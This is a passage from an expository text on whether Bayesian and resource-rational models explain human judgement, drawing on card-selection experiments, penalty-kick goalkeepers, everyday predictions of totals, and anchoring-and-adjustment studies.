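The appeal to everyday expectations is easier to test. If people choose the 2 because they assume both properties are rare, they should choose it less often, and the 7 more often, when the properties are plainly common. Oaksford, Chater and Grainger (1999), in *Probabilistic Effects in Data Selection*, varied the probabilities in four experiments. In the first, 128 people tested rules about different subjects. The researchers had chosen these rules after checking how probable people thought each property was. The probabilities affected which cards people chose, but only partly as the model predicted.

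This was a harder test than the fit to the 34 experiments, but the result was mixed, and Oaksford and Chater list four other sets of experiments reported to contradict the model. Ragni and colleagues compared theories of the task using 228 experiments and proposed a non-Bayesian model. But *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask*, a web page about the dispute, includes a critique which found that this model was not identifiable and often failed to fit the data.

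### Goalkeepers who dive

Modellers disagree about what people are trying to find out in the card task, but a goalkeeper's aim in a penalty kick seems much clearer. The ball takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper must decide whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre at about the same time as the taker decides where to shoot. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, analysed 286 kicks from top leagues and championships, leaving out shots that missed the goal.

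| Goalkeeper's choice | Share of kicks | Shots saved |
|---|---|---|
| Dive left | 49.3% | 14.2% |
| Dive right | 44.4% | 12.6% |
| Stay in the centre | 6.3% | 33.3% |

On these figures, goalkeepers would save more than twice as many penalties by staying where they are. They have plenty of practice and a lot of money at stake, yet they dive about 94% of the time.

The figure for staying is uncertain, however, because it comes from 6 saves in only 18 kicks. Takers aimed 10 of those 18 shots (56%) at the centre, compared with 29% of shots overall. The goalkeepers who stayed may have picked up a clue from the taker or been lucky. If the direction of the shot were unrelated to the goalkeeper's choice, and goalkeepers still stopped the same share of shots in each direction, staying would save about 17% of shots. Diving would save about 12% on the left and 11% on the right, so staying would still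 be better, but by much less.

### A utility for being seen to try

Bar-Eli and colleagues call the behaviour an action bias. They argue that because goalkeepers normally dive, a goalkeeper feels worse about letting in a goal after standing still than after diving. They treat this feeling as the source of an error, but a modeller can include it in the utility function, and then diving becomes the best choice.

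Suppose that a goal costs the goalkeeper 1 point after a dive and 1 + c points after standing still, where c is the extra embarrassment. Using the observed save rates, diving left is better than staying if

(1 + c) × 0.667 > 0.858,

which is true whenever c is above about 0.29. With the adjusted save rates of 17% and 12%, c need only exceed 0.06. So a goalkeeper who minds a goal just 6% more after standing still could be right to dive. A modeller who sets c at zero would call the same dive a mistake, and the dive itself gives no reason to prefer either value, which is also a difficulty for any machine that tries to infer wants from choices.

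Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, accept that modellers routinely tweak an ideal model to bring it closer to what people do, but deny that this makes the approach unfalsifiable. The tweak to the goalkeeper's utility function would be harmless if researchers could measure c separately.

Bar-Eli and colleagues did look for separate evidence. They asked 32 of Israel's top goalkeepers how bad they would feel, on a scale from 1 to 10, if they let in a goal after diving right, diving left or staying in the centre. Fifteen gave the maximum score to all three, and two gave all three the same lower score. Eleven of the other 15 said they would feel worse after staying, and four said the opposite. By chance, a split at least this favourable to the theory would occur about 6% of the time.

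The survey weakly supports the idea that some goalkeepers mind standing still. It does not show how much they mind, because there is no known way to convert points on a scale of bad feeling into goals. It also does not separate private regret from fear of what other people will think.

### Treating the kick as a game

A modeller can also make the dives look sensible by changing the assumed problem rather than the utility function. The 2007 calculation treats the shots as given and computes the goalkeeper's best response. But takers respond to goalkeepers too. If goalkeepers always stayed in the centre, takers would soon aim every shot at the sides, as Bar-Eli and colleagues themselves noted.

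Azar and Bar-Eli (2009), in *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?*, analysed the same 286 kicks as a game between two players. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing strategy. For each goal, Azar and Bar-Eli gave the taker 1 point and the goalkeeper −1, and they gave no points for looking good. Using the observed scoring rates, they calculated that goalkeepers should stay in the centre for 11.0% of kicks, or about 31. Goalkeepers actually stayed there for 6.3%, or 18 kicks.

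Most of the apparent error therefore disappears without any assumption about embarrassment. Azar and Bar-Eli also tried other ways of predicting the players' choices, such as picking each direction equally often, but none fitted as well as the equilibrium. The two papers are compatible because takers aimed at the centre more often than they would in equilibrium (28.7% of shots against 20.3%), which made staying more worthwhile.

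The 11% is uncertain because it depends on how often a goalkeeper who stays can stop a central shot, and the observed rate of 60% comes from only 10 kicks. An earlier analysis by the economists Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose assumed that the goalkeeper always stops such a shot. Using that assumption in Azar and Bar-Eli's equations lowers the recommended share to about 7%, which is almost exactly how often goalkeepers actually stayed.

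A larger study, *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009), used 1,043 kicks from the German Bundesliga and data from the earlier studies. It concluded that goalkeepers are very close to optimal on average, and that the supposed action bias is a useful rule of thumb. But this conclusion also depends on how the researcher models the game. Santos, in *Optimal Strategies in the Penalty Kick Game in Soccer*, modeled both players as able to commit early or wait for a clue about the other's move, and concluded from 1,083 kicks that players were not always optimal. Bransen, Janssen and Davis (2025), in *Stop Guessing*, also call it unrealistic to assume that the two players choose independently, because some goalkeepers react to the taker's movements.

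These disagreements are easier to resolve than one about embarrassment. Video can show whether a goalkeeper waits for the taker to commit, and data from more kicks will give better estimates of the save rates. The game account also predicts how goalkeepers should change their behaviour if takers start to aim at the centre more often.

### Finding out what players want

Changing the incentives would test more directly whether goalkeepers dive to avoid blame. Cognition and Culture's *The social rationality of footballers* suggests that if the 2007 findings became widely known, people might stop blaming goalkeepers who stand still, and goalkeepers would then stand still more often. But goalkeepers who had simply misjudged the odds would also stand still more often once they heard about the findings, so this prediction would not distinguish between the explanations. A better test would make standing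 still more acceptable without telling goalkeepers anything new about their chances of a save.

Uribe, Sanders and colleagues, in *Do Behavioral Considerations Cloud Penalty-Kick Location Optimization in Professional Soccer*, investigated whether penalty takers care how a failure looks as well as whether they score. According to a summary by thexgfootballclub, *Are Players Chasing the Best Outcome or Just Playing It Safe?*, the study covered 536 kicks in European club competitions. About 13% of high shots missed the goal and 5% were saved, compared with about 2% and 24% of low shots. High shots scored more often (roughly 82% against 74%), but takers mostly shot low. The researchers concluded that takers give up some chance of scoring to avoid the embarrassment of missing the goal altogether.

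This explanation has the same weakness as the goalkeeper's c, because the researchers inferred the dislike of missing from the choices it is meant to explain. The players who shoot high may also be the ones who are good at it, in which case the others would not score 82% of the time by shooting high.

If players dive or shoot low for the sake of appearances, they should do so less when nobody is watching. The Covid-19 pandemic nearly provided this test, because professional teams played in empty stadiums. Ferraresi and Gucciardi (2021), in *Who chokes on a penalty kick?*, used the closures to study how social pressure affects performance. *An investigation into the effect of audiences on the soccer penalty kick* (2025) found that home players missed fewer penalties without a crowd, and called for more detailed measures of what goalkeepers do. Researchers could easily use match recordings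 to count whether goalkeepers stay in the centre more often in an empty stadium. A lack of change would not rule out embarrassment, since team-mates, coaches and television viewers were still watching.

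## Everyday predictions: measured priors and simple rivals

The priors in the speed and card models came largely from the judgements the modellers wanted to explain. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) took most of its priors from public records instead. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to predict a total from a part, such as a film's final earnings from its earnings so far, and found that the typical answer was close to the best one for most of the quantities they tried. Critics then showed that a much cruder model could fit the same answers, and that the "best" answer depended on assumptions nobody had measured.

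### The experiment

Two groups of undergraduates, 208 in one and 142 in the other, filled in a short survey in which each student made one prediction about each of five quantities. The quantities, across both groups, were film earnings, film running times, the lengths of poems, life spans, the reigns of pharaohs, terms in the US House of Representatives, cake baking times, time on hold on the telephone, and the lengths of marriages. Each question gave one of five starting values. For example, a student might read that a man is 39 and predict the age at which he will die.

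Griffiths and Tenenbaum then gathered real totals from websites, including the earnings of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems and the baking times of 619 cakes. These totals have very different distributions. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve centred on 75 years, so 75 is a sensible prediction for a man of 18 or a man of 39. Film earnings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. A film that has already earned a lot may well be one of those few, so the predicted total should keep rising with the earnings so far.

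Suppose a film has earned t = $40 million. The prior for its final total T is proportional to T<sup>−γ</sup>, where γ sets how quickly large totals become rare. For the evidence likelihood, Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that a person is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. The probability of hearing about it at t is then proportional to 1/T, provided that T is at least t. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

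P(T | t) ∝ T<sup>−γ</sup> × 1/T, for T ≥ t.

It follows that the film has a probability of (t/x)<sup>γ</sup> of earning more than x. The model's prediction is the median, the value that the total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Setting the probability to one half gives

prediction = 2<sup>1/γ</sup> × t.

The γ that best fits the real earnings is about 1.7, which gives a multiplier of 1.5. The model therefore predicts $60 million for this film and $9 million for one that has earned $6 million.

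Griffiths and Tenenbaum described the students' median answers as indistinguishable from the optimal ones for life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the House. The answers for cake baking times were also close, although those times follow no simple curve. Griffiths and Tenenbaum dropped the marriage question because 52% of the students answered that the marriage would last forever.

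### What the measured priors settled

For these six quantities, the model had no number that Griffiths and Tenenbaum could adjust to fit the students' answers, and it could easily have failed. The students' answers ruled out a simpler Bayesian model that gives every quantity the same vague prior. That model always doubles the starting value, so it predicts that a man of 83 will live to 166.

In their 2012 reply to Bowers and Davis, Griffiths and colleagues called this study one of the rare cases in which a Bayesian model is used to argue that people behave optimally, and they agreed that such an argument needs strong constraints on the model. Hahn argues that the Bayesian approach is not inherently flexible, citing other Bayesian models with no free parameters, whose priors come from the environment or from people's own estimates.

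The other two quantities were weaker tests. Students overestimated the reigns of pharaohs, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 undergraduates how long a typical reign lasted. The median answer was 30 years, about twice the figure the records imply. With a prior based on this answer, the model adds about 12 years to the reign so far instead of 6 or 7, and its predictions came close to the students' answers. Because the prior was measured separately, this is a much better explanation than one that relies on a prior chosen to fit. But it suggests that people reason well from inaccurate expectations, while the other results suggest that their expectations match the world. A modeller who can choose between these two standards after seeing the data has two chances to succeed. For time on hold, where experts disagree about the true distribution, Griffiths and Tenenbaum fitted the prior to the students'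 answers, so the fit did not test the model.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum were also free to choose the decision rule. The median minimizes the average size of the error, the mean minimizes the average squared error, and the single most probable total has the best chance of being exactly right. For the $40 million film, the mean is about $96 million and the most probable total is $40 million. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no separate evidence of which goal the students had, but they did use the median for every quantity, which counts in their favour.

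### A rival with two remembered cases

Each student answered only once per quantity, so the close match with the optimum appeared only when Griffiths and Tenenbaum pooled many students' answers. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a reply that reuses the original title, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) asked whether individuals had the knowledge or only the crowd did. In their model, MinK, a person remembers a few cases, perhaps only two, and answers with the smallest one that exceeds the starting value. Someone who remembers men dying at 70 and 89 would predict 70 for a man of 50 and 89 for a man of 75. If no remembered case is large enough, the person adds a fixed percentage to the starting value.

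Such a person knows very little, but a group of them can look well informed because each remembers different cases. Choosing the smaller of two cases also favours smaller totals, much as the factor 1/T does in Bayes' rule. If people each remember two films that earned more than $40 million, their median answer under the power law above is about $65 million, close to the Bayesian answer of $60 million.

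With two cases per person, MinK fitted the 2006 data more closely than the Bayesian model did, while assuming that people knew less. But it also had more freedom to fit the data, because it had an adjustable percentage. Mozer and colleagues recommended a different percentage for life spans because the shared one fitted them very badly.

### Feeding people their own answers

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, separated the two models by asking each person about the same quantity repeatedly. They asked 35 people in Australia and the United States 20 questions about each of eight quantities, in a mixed order. After the first question about a quantity, the computer chose each new starting value at random between zero and the person's previous answer. For example, someone who predicted that a man would live to 80 might be asked about a man of 33 in the next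 lifespan question.

Under MinK, the answers soon stop changing. A person who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 will eventually answer 70, and every later starting value will then be 70 or less, so the answer stays at 70. If a Bayesian instead answers by drawing a total at random from the posterior, the answers keep varying, and over many questions their distribution comes to match the person's prior, whatever the first starting value was.

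Lewandowsky and colleagues analysed the last ten answers for six quantities. To measure each model's error, they lined up the predicted and actual answers from smallest to largest and calculated the typical gap between them. They also measured the slope, which is how much each person's answer rose when the starting value rose by one unit. MinK implies a slope of zero once the answers have settled.

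| Quantity | Bayesian error | Two-case error | Average slope | People with a slope of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film earnings | 34.59 | 125.15 | 0.86 | 1 of 35 |
| Poem length | 3.56 | 2.86 | 0.65 | 3 of 35 |
| Life span | 7.42 | 6.43 | 0.22 | 9 of 35 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 3.33 | 16.85 | 0.82 | 3 of 35 |
| Film running time | 10.74 | 18.55 | 0.13 | 16 of 35 |
| Cake baking time | 6.97 | 10.92 | 0.22 | 5 of 35 |

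The average error was 11.10 for the Bayesian model and 30.13 for the two-case model. These averages are hard to interpret because they mix millions of dollars with lines, years and minutes, and film earnings account for most of the gap. Without films, the averages are about 6.4 and 11.1. The two-case model was slightly better for poems and life spans. The comparison was also uneven because the Bayesian predictions used the starting values each person actually saw, which came from that person's own earlier answers, while the MinK predictions came from simulated memories alone.

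The slopes are stronger evidence, because most people's answers about films, poems and pharaohs kept rising with the starting value, which should not happen if they relied on two fixed memories. Life spans and running times do less to distinguish the models, since a Bayesian's answers would also be nearly flat for most starting values.

The experiment's results count against the idea that people rely on a small set of cases that never changes, but they do not show that people consult a full distribution in their heads. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that a person could have a large store of cases and recall a few new ones for each question. With suitable weights on the recalled cases, this would give almost the same answers as the Bayesian model.

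The Bayesian decision rule had also changed since 2006, from reporting the median of the posterior to drawing from it at random. The earlier data fit either rule, since the median of many people's random draws is close to the median of the posterior. But the two rules lead to different results when people see their own answers again. If everyone multiplied film earnings by 1.5, the answers would typically shrink by almost half from one question to the next and soon approach zero, but people's answers did not. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are not enough to identify the prior and the decision rule separately.

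### How often modellers compare rational models

Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained more broadly in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) that researchers seldom compare several Bayesian models of the same task. Without such comparisons, researchers cannot tell which of a model's assumptions are responsible for its good fit. Jones and Love also argued, as Hahn recounts, that modellers generally neglect measurements of the environment and evidence about mental processes.

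Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that Bayesian researchers do compare models rigorously, within papers and across them, and pay attention to the environment when data on it exist. Research on Anderson's model of categories supports them. Hahn notes that researchers have tested the model with different ways of approximating the calculation and different settings for how readily people form new categories, and that one group found rival models that did better.

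The 2006 prediction study fits neither description neatly. It measured the environment unusually well and compared two kinds of prior, but the alternative prior, which always leads to a prediction of twice the observed value, was easy to beat. The study also did not compare different likelihoods or decision rules.

### Favourable tasks and convenient assumptions

Marcus and Davis (2013) argued in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* that modellers selectively report tasks on which people do well and choose assumptions that make the model fit.

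Marcus and Davis's main example of the first charge concerns physics. Peter Battaglia and colleagues found that people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall much as if they applied Newton's laws to slightly blurred perceptions. Marcus and Davis, in the supplement to their paper, applied the same model to a balance beam with 3 units of weight at distance 3 on the left and 4 units at distance 2 on the right. The left side goes down, because 3 × 3 is more than 4 × 2. The model predicts that people will get this right unless their typical error in judging distance is about 1.7 units, which is implausibly large. Yet children and many adults make mistakes on such problems, often because they compare the weights and ignore the distances. The model may still be right about towers, but that is poor evidence for a general theory of intuitive physics. Similarly, people who predict poem lengths sensibly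 can also let an irrelevant number sway their estimates, an error known as anchoring.

For the second charge, Marcus and Davis returned to the 2006 predictions. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight*, for example, took $158 million in its first three days and $533 million in all. A film that is still showing has therefore probably earned most of its final total, so multiplying its earnings so far by 1.5 gives too high a prediction. Marcus and Davis present this as a problem with the prior, but the error is in the likelihood, because the prior distribution of final earnings could be accurate.

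The poem question has the same weakness. Participants read the position of a friend's favourite line and predicted the length of the poem. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that every line was equally likely to be the favourite. Marcus and Davis examined a collection of favourite passages and found that these cluster at the beginnings and ends of poems. They then recalculated how many lines should remain after the favourite one.

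| Position of the line | Lines remaining: people's answers | If every line is equally likely | Using real favourite passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| 67 | 28 | 19 | 2 |

The original model is closer to people's answers in every row, so it still describes their behaviour better. But if "optimal" means making the best use of the facts about favourite lines, people's answers were far from optimal. The original graph also made the fit look better than it was, because it showed total length, and any sensible answer about line 67 must be at least 67. The corrected model has problems too, because the passages were usually several lines long and Marcus and Davis had to decide how to turn each into a single line.

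### What "blue" refers to

The dispute over decision rules centred on a language game by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman (2012). People saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. After learning that a speaker had used the word "blue" for one of these objects, they bet $100 on which one the speaker meant.

In Frank and Goodman's model, the listener first considers how the speaker chooses words. "Blue" applies to two of the objects, so its specificity is 1/2. "Circle" applies to one, so its specificity is 1. If speakers choose words in proportion to specificity, someone who means the circle says "blue" with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. Someone who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" also applies to two objects. Another group of people had indicated how likely they would be to refer to each object, which gave priors of 0.2 for the blue square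 and 0.4 for the circle. By Bayes' rule,

blue square : circle = 0.2 × 1/2 : 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 43 : 57.

The model then assumes that listeners split their money in these proportions, and the actual bets were close to this. Marcus and Davis kept the priors and changed the decision rules:

| How the speaker chooses a word | How the listener bets | Blue square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to specificity | In proportion to probability | $43 | $57 |
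| In proportion to specificity | Everything on the more probable object | $0 | $100 |
| Always the most specific word | Either way | $100 | $0 |

In the last row, a speaker who meant the circle would have said "circle", so "blue" must mean the square. Marcus and Davis consider these winner-take-all rules easier to justify, because such rules maximise expected utility. They also object that the model considers only four words. If speakers could also say "round", the original rules would favour the square by about 56 to 44.

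But Frank and Goodman also asked a third group to bet on which word they themselves would use. When referring to the circle, this group put about two thirds of their money on "circle", as the proportional rule predicts. Marcus and Davis reply that the instructions told people to divide the money according to how likely they were to use each word, which discouraged them from betting everything on one. They suspect that in a real conversation everyone would say "circle". Recording what speakers actually say would settle that part of the argument.

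### The reply and the rejoinder

*Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015) defended the communication models by arguing that they had consistently used the same decision rule. Frank had made the case more fully in a 2014 blog post, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)*. The proportional rule had already appeared in a 2009 paper with an earlier model and a separate, large dataset, so he and Goodman had not chosen it to fit the 2012 bets. The model had no fitted parameters, and at least two groups had repeated the experiment with very similar results. Frank concluded that the only remaining complaint was that researchers should try the model on more tasks.

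The use of the rule in 2009 strongly counters the accusation of tinkering. The replications are less relevant because they show that people's predictions are stable, not that the model explains them correctly.

In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis conceded that the communication models were more consistent than they had acknowledged. Their larger objection was that the decision rule still varies across the field. The 2006 prediction model uses the median, the tower model uses the most probable outcome, and a study of infants assumes they choose in proportion to probability. Two studies of how people predict a bouncing ball used different rules for very similar tasks, and one tuned four parameters to fit the data. Marcus and Davis found no principle in the reply for deciding when to use each rule.

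Some variation in the decision rule is reasonable, since a person placing a bet and a person estimating a length have different goals. But researchers should choose the rule based on the goal before they see the results. Otherwise, the Bayesian approach as a whole can fit almost anything, even if the rule in each study is sensible.

### A fairer comparison

For the film question, researchers could reduce this freedom by asking a separate group, before anyone makes a prediction, what films usually earn and when in a film's run people tend to hear about it. The answers would measure the prior and the likelihood. The researchers would also need to say in advance whether they are testing people's predictions against the real world or against people's own beliefs, so that they could not count a failure by one standard as a success by the other.

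Researchers could use half of the quantities to choose a response rule (the median, a random draw or the most probable value), then keep that rule for the other half and for similar tasks elsewhere. They should also test a version of MinK that recalls new cases for each question, and both models should use the same starting values and a similar number of adjustable parameters. A new condition could then help to distinguish the models. If people learn that the $40 million figure comes from a film's opening weekend, a Bayesian model with a measured likelihood predicts a specific rise in their answers, while MinK predicts no change because its answer depends only on the starting value and the remembered totals.

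## Anchoring: explaining a bias by adding a cost of thinking

Marcus and Davis cited anchoring as an example of an error that models of sensible prediction leave out. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from a number they have in mind, the anchor, and adjust it towards a better answer, but usually not far enough.

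Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, argued that stopping short may be the best policy for someone with limited time. Each adjustment takes time, and later adjustments improve the estimate less than earlier ones, so eventually another adjustment isn't worth the time. This account makes an apparent error optimal by adding a cognitive cost, which nobody can observe directly.

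### Adjusting one step at a time

In the model, a person repeatedly considers a small random change to their current estimate. They accept the new value if it is more plausible given what they know. If it is less plausible, they accept it only some of the time, such as half the time if it is half as plausible. Statisticians use the same procedure to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. After enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the estimate, so a person with unlimited time would show no anchoring. The model assumes that people take the number of steps that minimises the expected cost of error plus the cost of time, but does not explain how they find that number.

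A simplified example shows how much the added cost can explain. Suppose an estimate starts 64 units from the truth, each step halves the remaining error, each unit of error costs p points, and each step costs c points. After k steps,

total cost = p × 64/2<sup>k</sup> + c × k.

If p is 1, step number k saves 64/2<sup>k</sup> points, so it is worth taking when c is less than that. Stopping after k steps is therefore best when c lies between 64/2<sup>k+1</sup> and 64/2<sup>k</sup>. Someone who stops after three steps, with an error of 8 remaining, must have a c between 4 and 8, and someone who stops after one step must have a c between 16 and 32. Every number of steps is best for some value of c, so if the modeller may choose c afterwards, no single stopping point can be evidence against the model.

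A second condition changes this. Suppose c is 5, and the experimenter then doubles either the price of error or the cost of a step:

| Steps | Remaining error | Total cost | Total cost if errors cost twice as much | Total cost if steps cost twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 1 | 32 | 37 | 69 | 42 |
| 2 | 16 | 26 | 42 | **36** |
| 3 | 8 | **23** | 31 | 38 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | **28** | 44 |
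| 5 | 2 | 27 | 29 | 52 |

The best number of steps rises from three to four when the penalty for errors increases, and falls to two when the penalty for each step increases. The same holds for any c between 4 and 8, so the modeller does not need to know its exact value. Doubling both penalties should not change the best number of steps. If people took fewer steps when the penalty for errors increased, the modeller would have to give up the model or change another assumption, such as by assuming that higher stakes make people nervous, which makes every step harder.

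A failure to take more steps would be easier to explain away. People may care about accuracy for its own sake, so doubling the payment for accuracy might raise the price they put on error by only a fifth. The fourth step would then save 4.8 points and cost 5, and they would still stop after three. The model's firmest prediction is therefore that a higher price of error should never reduce adjustment and a higher price of time should never increase it.

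### Putting a price on time and error

Lieder and colleagues tested these directions with a task about buses. After seeing ten earlier departures on a route, people saw on a timeline when a traveller reached the bus stop and when the buses were due, and clicked on the moment they expected the traveller to board. Each prediction earned up to 100 points. Some conditions deducted 10 points per unit of error, and some deducted 30 points per second. Everyone made 20 predictions under each of the four combinations of these penalties. The stakes were small, as 100 points were worth one cent in the first experiment.

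To measure adjustment, Lieder and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's predictions in each condition:

prediction = α + β × correct value.

In the model, β is the share of the distance from the anchor to the correct value that the person covers, and the anchor is α/(1 − β). For example, if α is 4.5 minutes and β is 0.4, the anchor is 7.5 minutes. When a bus leaves 20 minutes late, this person moves 5 minutes up from the anchor, which is 40% of the way to the correct value, and predicts 12.5 minutes. These figures are close to the averages in the first experiment.

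For that experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people online and kept 24, excluding those who had misunderstood the task. They gave participants no anchor, so they inferred one from the fitted line. For the second experiment, they recruited 60 people and kept 43. Before each prediction, they asked participants whether the traveller would leave before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor.

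| Price of time | Price of error | Average adjustment, own anchor | Average adjustment, supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Adjustment moved in the predicted directions in both experiments. Charging for time reduced it from 51% to 31% in the first and from 37% to 28% in the second. Charging for errors raised it from 32% to 50% and from 27% to 38%. Adding both charges left it almost unchanged, as expected under the model. People also answered faster and less accurately when charged for time, which suggests that they were trading accuracy for speed.

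The experimenters set the two prices, and fitted α and β to the predictions. They did not need to measure or fit the cost of a single adjustment, because they tested only the direction of change. They therefore can't be accused of choosing a convenient cost. But a test of direction alone is easy to pass, since almost any theory in which people respond to incentives would predict that they hurry when time costs money and take more care when errors do.

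### Directional success and optimal stopping

Lieder and colleagues conclude that people seem to choose the number of adjustments rationally, and that the anchoring bias may not be a cognitive bias. The averages in the table do not establish this. When participants lost many points for taking time and none for errors, a person who cared only about points should have clicked immediately without adjusting. Yet people covered about a fifth of the distance in one experiment and a quarter in the other. Perhaps they like to be right even when it earns them nothing, or perhaps some adjustment takes no time. Both explanations are reasonable, but they rely on a preference or an adjustment time that the experiments did not measure.

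The measure of adjustment also includes unavoidable error. The computer drew each departure time at random from those still possible after the traveller had arrived, so even an ideal predictor with unlimited time would have guessed too late for the earliest departures and too early for the latest ones. The fitted line counts this error as incomplete adjustment, and it would also count careless clicking by people in a hurry. An adjustment of 42% is therefore not evidence that someone stopped less than halfway to an answer they could have reached.

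The results with supplied anchors support the same conclusion. The low anchor was 3 minutes after the first bus was due, and the high anchor was 3 minutes after the second. In the example Lieder and colleagues give, the buses ran 20 minutes apart, so the anchors were also 20 minutes apart. If people had started from these anchors and covered only 28% of the distance to the truth, their average predictions should have differed by about 14 minutes, but they differed by only 2. The anchors did influence people, but most of the apparent shortfall must have come from something else.

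*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) offers another explanation for why people stop early, proposing that they adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose the truth is 50 and anything from 40 to 60 seems plausible. A person who starts at 0 and a person who starts at 20 would both stop at 40. If they instead took three steps, each halving the error, they would stop at about 44 and 46. Lieder and colleagues say that quantitative comparisons, which they report separately, favour their model over this one. But people could also accept a narrower range of values as plausible when errors have larger penalties, so the direction of the incentive effects alone does not distinguish the two theories.

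*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* reports that, in seven studies with 5,279 people, irrelevant cues about what counted as an extreme adjustment changed how far people adjusted. For example, fewer people adjusted by at least 6 units when 6 was the most the experimenters allowed than when the limit was 15. A trade-off between time and error gives no reason to expect this difference. A modeller could add a penalty for extreme answers, but without separate evidence for that penalty, adding it would only restate the finding.

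To show that people make the best trade-off, and not merely a sensible one, researchers would need to test more than two levels of each penalty. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish a gradual change in the number of adjustments from a switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking. In the halving example, a person would add a step each time the penalty for error doubled, whereas someone with only two ways of thinking would switch only once.

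### Costs fitted to earlier experiments

The same group had also used the model to simulate ten known anchoring effects. The researchers asked a separate group of people what they believed about each quantity and how uncertain they were. For most of the experiments, the researchers then fitted two numbers to the published results: the average step size and the cost of a step relative to the cost of error.

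One of these simulations made a prediction that could easily have failed. Earlier studies had found that paying people for accuracy reduced anchoring when they supplied their own anchor, such as water's usual boiling point when they estimated its boiling point on Mount Everest. Payment made no difference when the experimenter supplied the anchor. The model best fit the estimates from people's own anchors with five adjustment steps without payment and nine with it. With these numbers of steps, it predicted an adjustment of about 44% from supplied anchors whether or not people were paid. The reason is that people happened to know less about the quantities in the supplied-anchor questions. When a person hardly knows which values are plausible, a step in the wrong direction is almost as likely to be accepted as a step in the right one, so extra steps do little to reduce anchoring.

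This explanation relies on measured uncertainty and on step counts fitted to other questions. The fitted costs are harder to believe. In another simulated experiment, some people had to remember a string of eight letters while they made their estimates. Matching their smaller adjustments required a step cost of 4.58% of the cost of error, compared with 0.003% for people with nothing to remember. Remembering eight letters would make each step about 1,500 times as costly, although the fitted number of steps fell only from 60 to 14.

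The ratios are this large because each step gains less than the one before, so a modest change in the number of steps implies a large change in cost. In the halving example, someone who takes ten steps instead of three must have a cost about 128 times smaller. The fitted step counts also varied widely between experiments, from 5 to 1,000, partly because a few large steps can produce the same adjustment as many small ones. The amount of adjustment alone therefore doesn't determine both the size and the number of steps. Knowing how long one step takes would help, but nobody can measure that directly.

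### Time limits that made no difference

If people stop adjusting because time is short, a deadline should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people. They found no effect of time limits on anchoring. The average correlation was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

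Two of the four studies cannot show whether a deadline strengthens anchoring. In one that asked for distances between cities, the anchors pushed estimates away instead of attracting them, and in one that asked people to judge the number of letters in a grid, the anchors had no reliable effect. These results do show how much anchoring depends on the task.

In a third study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. The anchors had a very large effect, and a two-minute limit cut the median time on the task from 266 seconds to 124. But people without a limit answered nearly all 30 questions, while most people with a limit answered only 12 to 17. Both groups spent roughly nine seconds on each question, so the limit may hardly have reduced the time people had to adjust away from the anchor for each question.

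The remaining study is the best test. In it, 368 people answered standard anchoring questions, such as how many countries belong to the United Nations, with or without a seven-second limit. People with the limit took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for those without it. The anchors had a strong effect on both groups, but the effect was no larger under time pressure.

Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the theory that people adjust steadily away from the anchor until they run out of time. The resource-rational model is harder to refute this way. It already allows steps in both directions. Röseler and colleagues also set deadlines rather than putting a price on time, and they did not pay for accuracy. In the halving example, a deadline that allows five steps does not affect someone who would stop after three. Simulations of supplied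 anchors, using questions from the same standard set, had also predicted that a few extra steps would barely matter when people know so little.

These defences are legitimate, and the last one predates the new data, but they make the bus experiments less useful for explaining ordinary anchoring. Röseler and colleagues object that the bus task differs so much from the usual ones that it is hard to tell whether its effects are anchoring. Neither their own theory nor the resource-rational model specifies how long an adjustment takes, so a defender of either can always suggest that people finish adjusting before any practical deadline. The most direct way to compare the two sets of results would be to ask the standard questions with the bus experiment's prices for time and error.

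### Is the aim to rationalise irrationality?

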